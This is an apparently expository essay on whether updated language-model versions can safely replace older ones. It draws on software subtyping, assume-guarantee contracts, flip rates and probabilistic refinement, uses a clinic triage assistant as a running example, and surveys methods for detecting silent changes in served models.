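Some replacements that look like improvements break the rules. A 64-bit integer can't replace a 32-bit one, because a program may rely on an overflow exception that no longer occurs. The reverse replacement also fails, because sums that used to fit now overflow and raise an exception. Liskov and Wing solve this with a common type called integer, which doesn't specify a size and has no objects of its own. A program written for that type can use either size, as long as it doesn't depend on when overflow happens.

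A model provider faces the same tradeoff. A loose specification lets more updates qualify as substitutes but gives the integrator less to rely on.

### Extra methods and shared objects

The stack also has a method that the bag lacks, `swap_top`, which replaces the top item. A program that treats the object as a bag never calls `swap_top`, so the method wouldn't matter if that program were the only one using the object. Most earlier definitions of subtyping ignored such methods.

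Liskov and Wing had to account for the methods a subtype adds because they had in mind systems like Thor, a database in which many users share objects that outlive any one program. In their example, one user sets up a directory of bags, a second user puts a stack in it, and both go on using the stack. The first user, who knows only that the object is a bag, sees the results when the second occasionally calls `swap_top`.

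The bag's history constraint is that its bound never changes. `swap_top` leaves the bound alone, so it is permitted, and the first user was never entitled to assume that the contents would stay the same. By contrast, a "fat set" is a set of integers with a method for inserting items but none for deleting them, and its history constraint is that an integer, once in the set, stays in it. A set that also has a delete method is not a subtype of the fat set, even if its insert method behaves identically, because another user could delete an item that the first user was entitled to rely on.

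The 1994 paper also gives an alternative that needs no written constraint, in which the designer explains each extra method as a program made of the old ones. For example, `swap_top(i)` has the same effect as `pop()` followed by `push(i)`. An extra method that can be explained this way can't produce any history that wasn't already possible.

This alternative needs a stricter rule for preconditions. For example, a type of on-screen window might have a `move` method that accepts only movements up and to the right. Nothing explicitly states that windows never move down, but a user can infer it from the method. A new type whose `move` accepts any direction still accepts every old call, so it passes the ordinary precondition rule, but it breaks the user who relied on windows never moving down. The alternative therefore requires the two preconditions to be identical.

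Liskov and Wing prefer written constraints. Users may then rely only on the history properties that the specification lists, and the designer has to remember to list every one that matters.

Their specifications also contain a "modifies" clause, which lists the only objects a method may change. The clause for `put` lists the bag. `card`, which counts the items, has no such clause, so it may change nothing. A "modifies" clause lets the designer promise that all other objects will stay the same without naming them. A provider would like to be able to write the equivalent for an update, such as "this version formats code differently, and nothing else has changed".

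### Refinement between contracts

Liskov and Wing's rules concern types in a programming language. Engineers who assemble cars and aircraft from other companies' subsystems needed something similar for any kind of component, including ones that run continuously and interact with the physical world. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, write a contract as a pair (A, G). A is the assumption, the circumstances in which others may use the component, and G is the guarantee, what the component does in those circumstances. Both are sets of runs, where a run is a complete history of the component's inputs and outputs. If M is the set of runs a component can produce, the component satisfies the contract when

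M ∩ A ⊆ G,

which means that every run that respects the assumption also keeps the guarantee.

Suppose the old component has the contract (A, G) and the proposed replacement has (A′, G′). The new contract refines the old one when

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) calls refinement the proper notion of substitutability for contracts. Under refinement, a replacement works wherever the old component did and does nothing that the old guarantee ruled out.

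The formula needs one convention, and an example shows why. Suppose the clinic's old model comes with a contract that assumes messages in English and guarantees an "urgent" field. The new contract covers English and French. It guarantees the field for English messages, while a French message gets either the field or a request to write in English. Read literally, G′ allows some replies without the field, so it doesn't fit inside G. But the old contract promised nothing about French, so nobody has lost anything. The convention, called saturation, is to add to each guarantee all the runs that fall outside its own assumption. The old guarantee then allows anything in response to French, and the new contract passes. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) writes the test with this built in. With the old contract as (A, G), it is

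(A ⇒ A′) ∧ ((G′ ∨ ¬A′) ⇒ (G ∨ ¬A)).

Contract refinement is more permissive than Liskov and Wing's rules. Suppose a new bag's `get` also accepts an empty bag and signals an exception for it. The new bag fails their exception rule, even though no caller who obeyed the old precondition could see that exception, but it passes contract refinement. The more permissive test is surely better for model updates, since a model that begins to read French shouldn't have to handle French as well as it handles English from the first day.

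Two results make refinement useful to a user like the clinic. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, used Coq, a program that checks proofs, to confirm that refinement holds exactly when every component that meets the new contract also meets the old one, and every environment that suited the old contract suits the new one. Comparing the two contracts is therefore enough, without comparing the components themselves. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) includes a lemma that extends refinement to assembled systems. If each part's new contract refines its old one, the new contract of the whole system refines the old contract of the whole. The clinic could then swap the model without changing its filters or paging code, and keep whatever guarantee it had derived from the parts.

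Contracts also determine who is at fault. The supplier is responsible if a call respects the assumption but the result breaks the guarantee, and is not responsible if the call breaks the assumption. Benveniste and colleagues wrote for industries such as car making, where manufacturers and their suppliers need to divide responsibility precisely. In their 2018 book, they attribute many supply-chain failures to incomplete descriptions of the conditions in which a part will operate.

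### Behavior that nobody promised

The bag in a popular library might always return its newest item because that was the easiest way to write it, although the specification allows any item. Over the years, a few programs come to depend on getting the newest, mostly without their programmers noticing. If the library's maintainers then replace the bag with a queue, those programs break, even though every rule permits the change.

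Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the contract promises. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, and Nordic APIs' *What Does Hyrum's Law Mean for API Design?* describes it as a problem that grows with the number of developers using an interface. The law is a rule of thumb that matches most maintainers' experience. Some designers try to prevent this dependence by making unpromised behavior visibly unreliable. The Go programming language, for example, starts each pass through a map, a kind of lookup table, at a random entry so that programmers don't come to rely on a particular order.

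Model outputs vary too, but usually not enough to discourage developers from relying on a behavior. The March 2023 GPT-4 followed Chen and colleagues' bracket instruction almost every time, so a developer who tried it on thirty inputs would most likely have seen thirty correctly formatted answers and written code for exactly that format.

The Sonnet 4.5 failure fits this pattern closely. If the team's prompt was the specification, Sonnet 4.5 was a legitimate substitute by Liskov and Wing's standard, and the older versions, like the bag that happened to return its newest item, had behaved in a way the specification didn't require.

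Machine learning makes the problem worse. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, explains this with a principle called CACE, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes its input signals together, so a change to one can alter how the model uses all the others. The paper extends the principle to learning settings, the choice of training data and nearly every other adjustment, which are the things a provider changes between versions.

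CACE is too strong as a literal claim, since the preference for elite graduates persisted through every change of model that Facchini examined. CACE is still right as a warning against assuming that a behavior is unaffected because the change was aimed at something else.

Sculley and colleagues also explain how an improvement can do damage. If a system has adjusted to a slightly miscalibrated signal, it gets worse when the signal's owner corrects the error without notice. The clinic could easily build such a dependence. If the old model flagged too many messages as urgent, a developer might add a rule that pages the nurse only when a flagged message also contains a word from a list of symptoms. If a new version flagged fewer messages, and more accurately, the rule would still filter them, and most of the messages it discarded would be real emergencies.

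The model's owner often can't know about dependencies like this. Sculley and colleagues call systems that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge "undeclared consumers", and suggest restricting access to prevent them. A provider of hosted models knows who its customers are, but it doesn't know about the clinic's list of symptoms.

Developers usually use version numbers to tell users whether an update is safe. In semantic versioning, a release has three numbers, such as 2.3.1. The developer raises the first for a change that breaks existing users' code, the second for a compatible addition, and the third for a compatible bug fix. Software that depends on the release can then update from 2.3 to 2.4 automatically but wait for a person to approve the move to 3.0.

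Semantic versioning works only if the author has declared what users may rely on. Without that declaration, every release counts as breaking under Hyrum's law, because with enough users, somebody will depend on any behavior that changes. The author, having promised nothing, could also argue that no release is breaking. Even a bug fix is ambiguous until a specification establishes which behavior is correct.

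Model names look like semantic version numbers but don't follow the rules of semantic versioning. Under those rules, the step from Claude Opus 5 to 5.5 would be a compatible addition, but it broke some requests that used to work. A provider could apply the rules to its request format, because its documentation lists which requests are valid, but applying them to the model's judgment would be much harder. If a new version flags 3% fewer of the clinic's messages, the change is a fix if the messages it stopped flagging came from patients with colds and a breaking change if they came from patients with chest pain, and no published specification covers that distinction.

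### The triage assistant as a contract

The clinic can try to write the specification itself. Each of Liskov and Wing's elements has a reasonable counterpart:

| Element | For the triage assistant |
|---|---|
| Precondition | A patient's message in English, below a set length, sent with the clinic's system prompt and settings |
| Postcondition | "urgent" is present and is true or false; it is true if the message describes an emergency; the draft leaves every dose as prescribed |
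| Exceptions | A server error, a refusal, or an answer cut off at the length cap |
| Invariant | No conversation marked urgent is in the ordinary queue |
| History constraint | A conversation marked urgent stays urgent until a nurse clears it |
| Modifies | The draft and the "urgent" field, and nothing else in the patient's record |
| Abstraction function | The code that turns the model's response into a field and a draft |

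Some of these rules apply to models almost unchanged. A program can check that "urgent" is present and is either true or false, and structured outputs can enforce this. The exception rule also applies. When Anthropic added new categories of refusal to Opus 5.5, integrators needed code to handle them, and Sonnet 4.5's clarifying question was in effect an exception that the team's program didn't handle.

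In Liskov and Wing's scheme, whoever defines the subtype writes the abstraction function. With model updates, each integrator writes its own, so one update can be a valid substitute for one customer but not for another. On Chen and colleagues' bracket instruction, for example, code that ignores capital letters would treat the March and June versions of GPT-4 as equivalent, while code that compares exact strings would reject the June version.

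Three of the elements don't have to depend on the model. The clinic's own code can keep urgent conversations out of the ordinary queue, store the urgent mark in a database and ignore any later "false", and give the model no tool that edits a prescription. No model update can then break those properties. This is especially useful for the history constraint, because a conversation can continue after the model version changes. If the provider moves an alias overnight or sends one flagged message to a fallback model, two models handle the same conversation, like the two users who share a stack. A model's new abilities would then raise the same questions as a subtype's extra methods.

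The precondition is harder to pin down. A hosted model accepts almost any text, so the provider's assumption A covers a very wide range of inputs, although a new refusal in effect narrows it. Every input also includes the clinic's system prompt, which the clinic tuned on the old version. Ma and colleagues found that one update can improve results with one prompt and worsen them with another, so a provider can't make a promise that holds for every possible prompt. A realistic promise would have to be limited to specified prompts or kinds of prompt.

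A "modifies" clause, which lists what a method may change, is hard to write for a model update because of CACE ("changing anything changes everything"). A programmer can read a method's code to see which objects it modifies, but nobody can yet read a model's weights and list the behaviors that a round of training left unchanged. A provider would therefore have to measure the model's behavior before promising that nothing else has changed.

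The mapping fits the postcondition least well. No program can check "It is true if the message describes an emergency", because the clinic has no exact definition of an emergency. As Sculley and colleagues point out, people turn to machine learning precisely when they can't express the behavior they want as ordinary software logic. The clinic can have nurses label a few hundred past messages as a test set and require the right answer on those, but passing that test doesn't prove that the model will classify the next message correctly.

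Liskov and Wing also assume that the old component meets its own specification. The clinic's old model almost certainly doesn't. If it misses one emergency in fifty, it violates the specification "urgent is true for every emergency". A new version that misses one in a hundred violates it too, although the clinic would prefer that version. To compare them, the clinic would have to restate the specification as a rate, which requires a definition of substitutability that allows for chance.

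## Defining substitutability for models whose answers vary

The simplest definition of substitutability, that the new version answers every message exactly as the old one did, is too strict for language models. Their answers to the same message vary, so the old version would fail that test against itself.

A usable definition of substitutability must count an unchanged model as a substitute for itself. It must also cover properties measured as rates, such as catching 98 out of 100 emergencies.

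### How often a version disagrees with itself

Chen and colleagues measured self-disagreement by running each version twice. *LLM4Trust* (2026), a study of how well language models evaluate trust, ran each input five times and reported an inconsistency rate:

inconsistency rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[the m answers to input i are not all identical]

Here n is the number of inputs, m is the number of runs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The result depends heavily on m, so a self-disagreement figure means little without the number of runs. If a model flags a certain message as urgent 98% of the time, two runs will differ 3.9% of the time, but five runs will include at least one difference 9.6% of the time.

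Integrators often try to remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero. In theory the model then always picks the most likely next token, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and so gives the same answer each time. In practice the hardware can still cause differences, for example through the way it runs calculations in parallel. Some models don't offer the setting, and others ignore it. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting without an error, but the setting has no effect, according to the company's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026).

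A model's results can vary on individual inputs while its overall success rate stays steady. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 software requirements and ran the task three times. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but only 33 of the requirements had the same number of valid test cases in all three runs.

Comparing probabilities therefore makes more sense than comparing single answers. Let x be an input, which includes the system prompt, the settings and the conversation so far. Let O(x) be the distribution of the old version's answers to x, meaning every possible answer with its probability, and N(x) the corresponding distribution for the new version.

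### Five candidate relations

A provider that recommends a replacement for a retired model implies that some relation holds between the two, usually without stating which. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) compared models that Groq, a hosting company, had retired with the replacements Groq recommended, using the same 50 cases. It concludes that the replacement "cannot be presumed behaviourally equivalent". The evidence is thin, because the old and new models ran with different caps on output and different reasoning settings, but the conclusion is a safe one. "Equivalent" could mean at least five things:

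| Relation | Condition | What an integrator could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Identical distributions | N(x) = O(x) for every input x | Every answer is exactly as likely as before |
| Distance bound | d(O(x), N(x)) ≤ ε for every input x | No kind of answer has become more or less likely by more than ε |
| Rate promise | f_new(S) ≤ f_old(S) + ε for every listed slice S | Failures in each listed group are at most ε more common |
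| Flip cap | flips(S) ≤ δ for every listed slice S | At most a share δ of the cases in each group go from right to wrong |
| Scope promise | The decision is the same for every x outside the declared scope | Decisions change only where the provider said they might |

In the distance bound, d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to the same set of answers. If the old version returns valid JSON for a message 99.9% of the time and the new one does so 99.0% of the time, then d is at least 0.009 for that message. Because d is the largest difference over all sets of answers, the difference for the set that an integrator's code accepts is at most d.

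In the rate promise, f(S) is the chance that an answer fails, averaged over the inputs in a slice S. A slice is a group of inputs fixed in advance, such as messages from patients with chest pain. Each slice needs a definition of failure. The tolerance ε is the largest increase in f(S) that the promise allows.

The flip cap limits negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines their rate as

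flips = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[the old answer to i was right and the new one is wrong].

*MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in many updates between open language models, with rates above 60% in the worst cases. Flips were more common where the overall gain was small. The highest rates need careful interpretation because the study scored tasks such as dialogue summarization on a continuous scale. Small drops in score easily count as flips on such a scale, but they probably matter less than errors such as a missed stroke.

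Identical distributions are the strictest of the five and are equivalent to a distance bound with ε = 0. A distance bound implies the rate promise with the same ε on every slice, including unlisted ones. The rate promise does not imply a distance bound, because a new version could get worse on half of a slice and better on the other half without changing the rate.

The flip cap also implies the rate promise. The change in the failure rate equals the rate of negative flips minus the rate of positive flips (cases that go from wrong to right), so the failure rate can't rise by more than the rate of negative flips. But the cap has to apply to each slice separately. If 5% of the clinic's messages are emergencies, a 1% cap across all messages would allow the new version to miss 20% of emergencies, all of which the old version caught.

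Two versions with identical answer distributions can still produce many flips, where the first is right on an input and the second is wrong. If a model gets an input right with probability p, the chance of a flip between two of its own runs is p(1 − p), so an unchanged model would fail a cap of zero flips. If the new version is within ε of the old one, the expected flip rate on an input is at most p(1 − p) + ε. A provider could therefore sensibly promise that the flip rate will exceed the old version's flip rate against itself by no more than a small margin.

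The scope promise forbids changes in decisions outside the declared scope and allows any change inside it, so a provider that declares a wide scope promises little. The promise also needs a definition of "decision" for a model whose answers vary. Suppose the decision is the answer the model gives most often. An update could then reduce the chance that a certain message is correctly flagged from 99% to 55%, raising the failure rate on that message from 1% to 45%, without breaking the promise. The scope promise therefore implies substitutability only if it also limits how far the probabilities may move.

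The strongest relations also forbid improvements. If the old version always missed an emergency and the new one always catches it, the distance between them on that message is 1, the maximum. A distance bound suits changes that aren't supposed to affect behavior, such as moving the same weights to different hardware. For an upgrade, a provider needs a one-sided relation, such as the rate promise or the flip cap, that limits only how much worse the model may get.

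### The triage assistant in numbers

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 past messages that nurses confirmed were emergencies, and runs each one once through both versions. The old version flags 980 and the new one flags 985.

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 968 | 12 | 980 |
| Old version misses | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Total | 985 | 15 | 1,000 |

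The failure rate fell from 2.0% to 1.5%, so a rate promise holds on these messages even with a tolerance of zero. But a promise that the new version would catch every emergency the old one caught is broken 12 times. The flip rate is 1.2%, which also breaks a flip cap of 1%.

For a clinic that relies on the model alone, the new version is better, and rejecting it because of the flips would mean missing five more emergencies per thousand. The flips matter if the rest of the downstream system has adapted to the old version's mistakes. Suppose the staff had noticed that the old version was bad at eye injuries, so a receptionist now checks every message that mentions an eye. If this check catches the 17 emergencies that the old version missed and the new one catches, the clinic caught 997 of the 1,000 before the update. After the update, the check adds nothing because the model already catches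 those 17, and nobody is checking for the 12 emergencies that only the new version misses. The clinic now catches 985, so its misses have risen from 3 to 15 even though the model's have fallen from 20 to 15.

A rate promise about the model can't rule this out, because the provider doesn't know about the receptionist. A flip cap helps more because it limits how many mistakes are new to the rest of the system. This is a strong reason for providers to report flips as well as averages.

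The 12 flips could also be noise. If every emergency had the same 98% chance of being caught, two runs of the old version would produce about 20 negative flips on average, more than the update did. If instead the old version gave the same answer every time, all 12 would be real changes. The clinic can't distinguish these cases from one run of each version. It needs to run the old version at least twice and compare the flips between those runs with the flips after the update.

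Stable mistakes probably make up a good share of the flips, as they did in the updates that Ma and colleagues studied. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that, in extreme cases, flips in image classifiers affect inputs on which the model was highly confident as well as ambiguous ones.

### Small losses across many updates

Liskov and Wing's subtype relation is transitive, so if a third type is a subtype of the second, and the second is a subtype of the first, the third can replace the first. A rate promise with a tolerance isn't transitive, because the permitted drops can add up. Suppose the provider promises at each update that the share of emergencies caught will fall by no more than one percentage point. Twenty updates could then take it from 98% to 78% without breaking any promise, and the clinic would miss eleven times as many emergencies. If updates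 came every sixty days, the interval between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, twenty would take a little over three years.

If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for medical software that sorts patients into two classes. They tracked sensitivity, the share of true cases the software catches, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 0.05 and at least one rose.

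In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 0.025 worse and the other 0.0125 better, alternating which one got worse. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but any two in a row left the software worse on both measures. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 when the policy compared each update only with the previous version, but ended at 0.779 when it compared each update with the original.

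A second simulation showed that a fixed baseline also has a weakness. The proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. Both measures started at about 0.70. Under the fixed-baseline policy, a version much worse than its predecessor could still beat the original, so the software fell back from its best level and sensitivity ended at 0.749. Sensitivity ended at 0.801 when each version was compared with the previous one.

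Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing each update with every version approved so far, with statistical corrections for the large number of comparisons. This policy ended at 0.778 in the first simulation and 0.799 in the second, close to the better of the two simpler policies each time. In a simulation where every proposed version was a large improvement, the policy reached nearly the same final accuracy as the others but took longer, so its specificity averaged over the whole period was 0.753, against 0.770 for comparison with the previous version. Feng and colleagues also concede that no such policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of progress, and they suggest a full human review every couple of years.

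An absolute floor is simpler. The provider promises, for example, that every version will catch at least 97% of emergencies on a named test set. With a tolerance of one point and a first version that catches 98%, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule for each update | Lowest rate allowed after twenty updates | Could the rate fall from 99.5% to 97%? |
|---|---|---|
| Within one point of the previous version | 78% | Yes, over three updates |
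| Within one point of the first version | 97% | Yes, in one update |
| Within one point of every earlier version | 97%, or higher if any version did better | No |
| At least 97% | 97% | Yes, in one update |

The floor is the only one of these rules that doesn't require comparison with an older version. This helps integrators, who often can't run the old model after the provider retires it. Stored results help only while the test messages and the prompt stay the same. If the clinic rewrites its system prompt in the fourth year, it can no longer find out how the first version would have performed with the new prompt.

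But somebody has to choose the floor, and the right number depends on the application. A floor of 97% might be fine for a clinic whose nurses read every message within the hour and unacceptable for one whose nurses leave messages until morning. A provider could set floors for a few common tasks, but it would probably choose numbers it was confident of meeting, well below what its current model achieves. The best promise would combine a floor with a comparison against every earlier version.

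### Small differences across many calls

Differences also build up within a single job. An agent, a program that uses a model to work through a task step by step, may call the model hundreds of times, and a slightly different answer early on can change all the later steps.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, worked out how far this can go. They study systems that move between states at random, and they call two states ε-bisimilar if, for any move that one can make, the other can make a matching move with a probability at most ε lower. The matching has to continue in the same way from the states that the moves lead to. They prove that over k steps, the probabilities of any set of possible histories differ by at most

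1 − (1 − ε)^k,

which is never more than kε. With a difference of 1% per call, this allows a difference of up to 9.6% after 10 calls and 39.5% after 50. For small values of kε, the limit is close to kε itself.

They also prove that some systems reach this limit. Suppose the old version of an agent never deletes a file without asking, and the new version does so with probability 1% at each call. The versions are nearly indistinguishable on any single call, but over a 50-call job the new one has a 39.5% chance of at least one unapproved deletion, while the old one has none. Another of their results implies that a person shown the full record of one such job, from a version chosen by coin toss, could guess the version correctly up to about 70% of the time.

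This is a worst case, since many agents notice and correct their mistakes, and an odd choice of words at step 3 may make no difference by step 50. The limit also requires the per-call bound to hold for every conversation the agent might have. A rate promise doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only average behavior on listed slices. The new version's early choices could lead it into situations the old version never encountered and no slice contains.

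The definition of closeness matters too. Some researchers used a looser one that compares only the chances of moving into whole groups of states that count as similar. Bian and Abate show that two systems can satisfy it for any ε above zero and still behave in opposite ways after two steps. In their counterexample, each state in a chain is within ε of the next, but the two ends are completely different. The looser definition treats the whole chain as one group, so it accepts two systems that go to opposite ends. The twenty updates had the same problem, where each version was close to the one before it.

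### What refinement does not preserve

Under contract refinement, the new contract allows only runs that the old one allowed, but this doesn't necessarily preserve everything an integrator cares about.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, distinguish properties of single runs from properties of a whole set of runs, which they call hyperproperties. "The assistant never writes to the network after reading a file" is a property of single runs, because each run either satisfies it or doesn't. If every run of a system satisfies it, removing some of the runs can't break it, so refinement preserves properties of this kind. A mean response time below one second is a hyperproperty. A system might have it because its slow runs are rare, and a refinement that removes the fast runs would have a much higher mean, even though the original system allowed every run that remains.

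Suppose the clinic's contract allows the assistant to either draft a reply to a routine message or pass the message to a nurse. The old version passes on 5% of the 400 routine messages it receives each day, so the nurses read 20. A new version that passes on all 400 still satisfies the contract for each message. Refinement doesn't protect the 5% rate because the contract doesn't specify it.

Secrecy can fail in the same way. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably. An observer who sees a 1 learns nothing certain, because the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. One refinement of this system always outputs the secret, so it reveals the secret to any observer even though each of its outputs was already possible.

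A clinic could have the same problem with its assistant's sign-offs. The contract might allow either "Take care" or "Best wishes", and the assistant might be able to see whether a patient has a condition that must stay confidential. If a new version writes "Take care" only to patients with that condition, every message uses a permitted sign-off, but anyone who compares enough messages can work out who has the condition.

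Researchers call this the refinement paradox. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that the name may be an overstatement, since refinement is meant to preserve the properties that a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. That is fair, but it doesn't help an integrator who assumed otherwise. The problem can also appear in ordinary programs. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) gives an example in which several parts of a program share a stack. The program keeps a value secret when it uses a simple stack but can leak the value when it uses a more elaborate one, even though the elaborate stack is a refinement of the simple one.

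Some stricter kinds of refinement preserve secrecy. Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, uses an idea from the computer scientist Carroll Morgan to state conditions under which a refinement is secure. However, according to *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025), secure refinement methods designed for programs that do one thing at a time can miss leaks when several processes run at once.

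Clarkson and Schneider also identify the hyperproperties that refinement preserves, which are those that still hold after any of the runs are removed. One example is "The same message always gets the same value of 'urgent'". Breaking it takes two conflicting runs, and removing runs can't create a conflict. Removing runs can change a rate, so a provider that wants to promise a rate has to write it into the specification. The same goes for secrecy of the kind in the sign-off example.

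### Formal theories of probabilistic replacement

In *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes*, Jonsson and Larsen (1991) specify a system as a set of states with moves between them, and label each move with a set of allowed probabilities. The specification allows every system whose probabilities fall within those sets. One specification refines another if the second allows every system that the first allows. *Parametric Verification* (2019) sets out a later form, the interval Markov chain, in which each set of allowed probabilities is a range.

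The clinic could specify that a message describing an emergency leads to a page with probability between 0.97 and 1. The old version, at 0.98, and the new one, at 0.985, would both meet this specification. A stricter one, with a range of 0.98 to 1, would refine it. These specifications work well for systems with a modest number of known states, like network protocols. But a language model's state includes the whole conversation, and nobody can list all possible conversations or state the right range for each. The clinic's single range covers an average over many different messages, so it is a rate promise on a slice.

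McIver and Morgan's *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems* starts from the text of a program, written in a small language with two kinds of choice. A probabilistic choice takes each branch with a stated probability, while a demonic choice may take either branch, and the user has to assume the worst. Combining them gives a specification such as "a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51".

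To compare programs, they imagine putting money on the possible final results. For any way of placing the money, one can calculate the average winnings that a program guarantees. A program refines another if it guarantees at least as much for every way of placing the money:

wp(old, payoff) ≤ wp(new, payoff) for every payoff.

Here wp(program, payoff) is the guaranteed average, calculated for each starting state by working backward through the program's text.

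Under this definition, the new triage model doesn't refine the old one, even though the clinic prefers it. A bet that pays one pound if the answer is "flagged" wins 98.5p on average with the new version and 98p with the old. But the same bet on "not flagged" wins only 1.5p with the new version, against 2p with the old. In general, a program with exact probabilities and no demonic choice can't be refined by anything that behaves differently, because the definition treats every outcome as one that a user might want.

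McIver and Morgan put the tolerance in the specification. They would say that a coin refines a coin within 5% of being fair, rather than that it refines a fair coin with 95% probability. If the specification is "flag an emergency with a probability of at least 0.97", both triage models refine it. Every later version must meet the same specification, so the tolerance doesn't add up over twenty updates. This is a good reason to prefer an absolute floor like this one to a promise about the previous version.

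Their method would need a program text that a person can reason about and a definition of which final results should earn money. A language model has no such text. Its weights determine its behavior, but nobody can work backward through them to find the guaranteed chance of flagging a heart attack. The clinic can't supply the definition either, because it hasn't defined an emergency exactly.

Behavioral metrics measure how far apart two systems are, rather than only whether they match. Van Breugel, Sharma and Worrell, in *Approximating a Behavioural Pseudometric Without Discount for Probabilistic Systems*, study one family of these metrics, in which a distance of zero means that two systems match exactly in every probability. ε-bisimulation is a related idea. Computing the closest match between systems with n states can take time proportional to n⁷, so n has to be small. For a system with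 infinitely many states, Bian and Abate first group similar states together. Their example is a weather model of a resort that tracks rain and humidity, with humidity divided into 1,000 bands. The simplified model gives a 0.365437 chance of two rainy days in a row within the next three, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003, and the exact answer is 0.365845.

The grouping works because nearly equal humidity leads to nearly equal chances of rain. But in language, one added word can call for the opposite answer, as in "I have chest pain" and "I have no chest pain." Without a way to group inputs that a model is sure to treat alike, nobody can calculate the distance between two versions over all inputs. A provider can only estimate it from the inputs it has tried.

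## Detecting that a served model has changed

Suppose the clinic tested and approved its triage assistant in the spring. In the fall, its code still uses the same model name, but the clinic wants to know whether the model behind that name has changed. An auditor who certified a model for a regulator has the same problem, and both usually see only the model's answers.

Outsiders can't reliably tell from a provider's own records whether a served model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served is the one its safety documents describe. OpenAI's responses include a field called `system_fingerprint`, which identifies the configuration that produced the answer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea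 and Mavroudis, 2026) recorded 69,600 of these fingerprints for six model names over two months, and no name kept a stable one, not even the dated snapshots. But a new fingerprint may only mean that OpenAI updated its serving software, so an outsider has to test the answers to learn whether they have changed.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. The auditor collects several answers to each of a fixed set of prompts from both a reference and the service under test. The reference can be the same service at an earlier date, so an integrator who saved the old answers can run the test even after the provider retires the old version.

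The test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same character. It then computes

distance = (average similarity among the old answers) + (average similarity among the new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new).

If the same model wrote the old and new answers, an old answer resembles a new one about as much as it resembles another old one, and the distance between the two sets is close to zero. To decide whether a measured distance is suspiciously large, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random into two sets many times, and count how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the measured one.

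Gao and colleagues tried the test on open models they had altered, for example by storing the weights at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It also detected a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts only asked the model to continue Wikipedia passages. This is more evidence that changing a model for one task can change its behavior on others.

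In the summer of 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models for their paper "Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?", using Meta's published weights as a reference. Outputs from 11 of the services differed measurably from the reference, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Outputs from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All of Together AI's services passed, and the paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company.

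### Cheaper checks

A one-dollar audit is affordable once, but expensive to run every hour on hundreds of services. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate that hourly model equality testing of one service would cost $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for their own method.

One way to detect a change is to track log probabilities. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records these numbers. They fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the method averages them over several requests and uses a permutation test to check whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. In experiments on small open models, it could detect a single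 step of fine-tuning on one example.

They then watched 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't share details and two didn't reply. None of the 37 changes was in the 19 OpenAI services, which included `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, the snapshot that Liu accused OpenAI of changing in 2026. That snapshot showed no change between June and December 2025. The unstable fingerprints therefore probably reflect mostly changes that barely affect the answers, though the two studies may not cover the same models or months, and the monitoring ignored small shifts.

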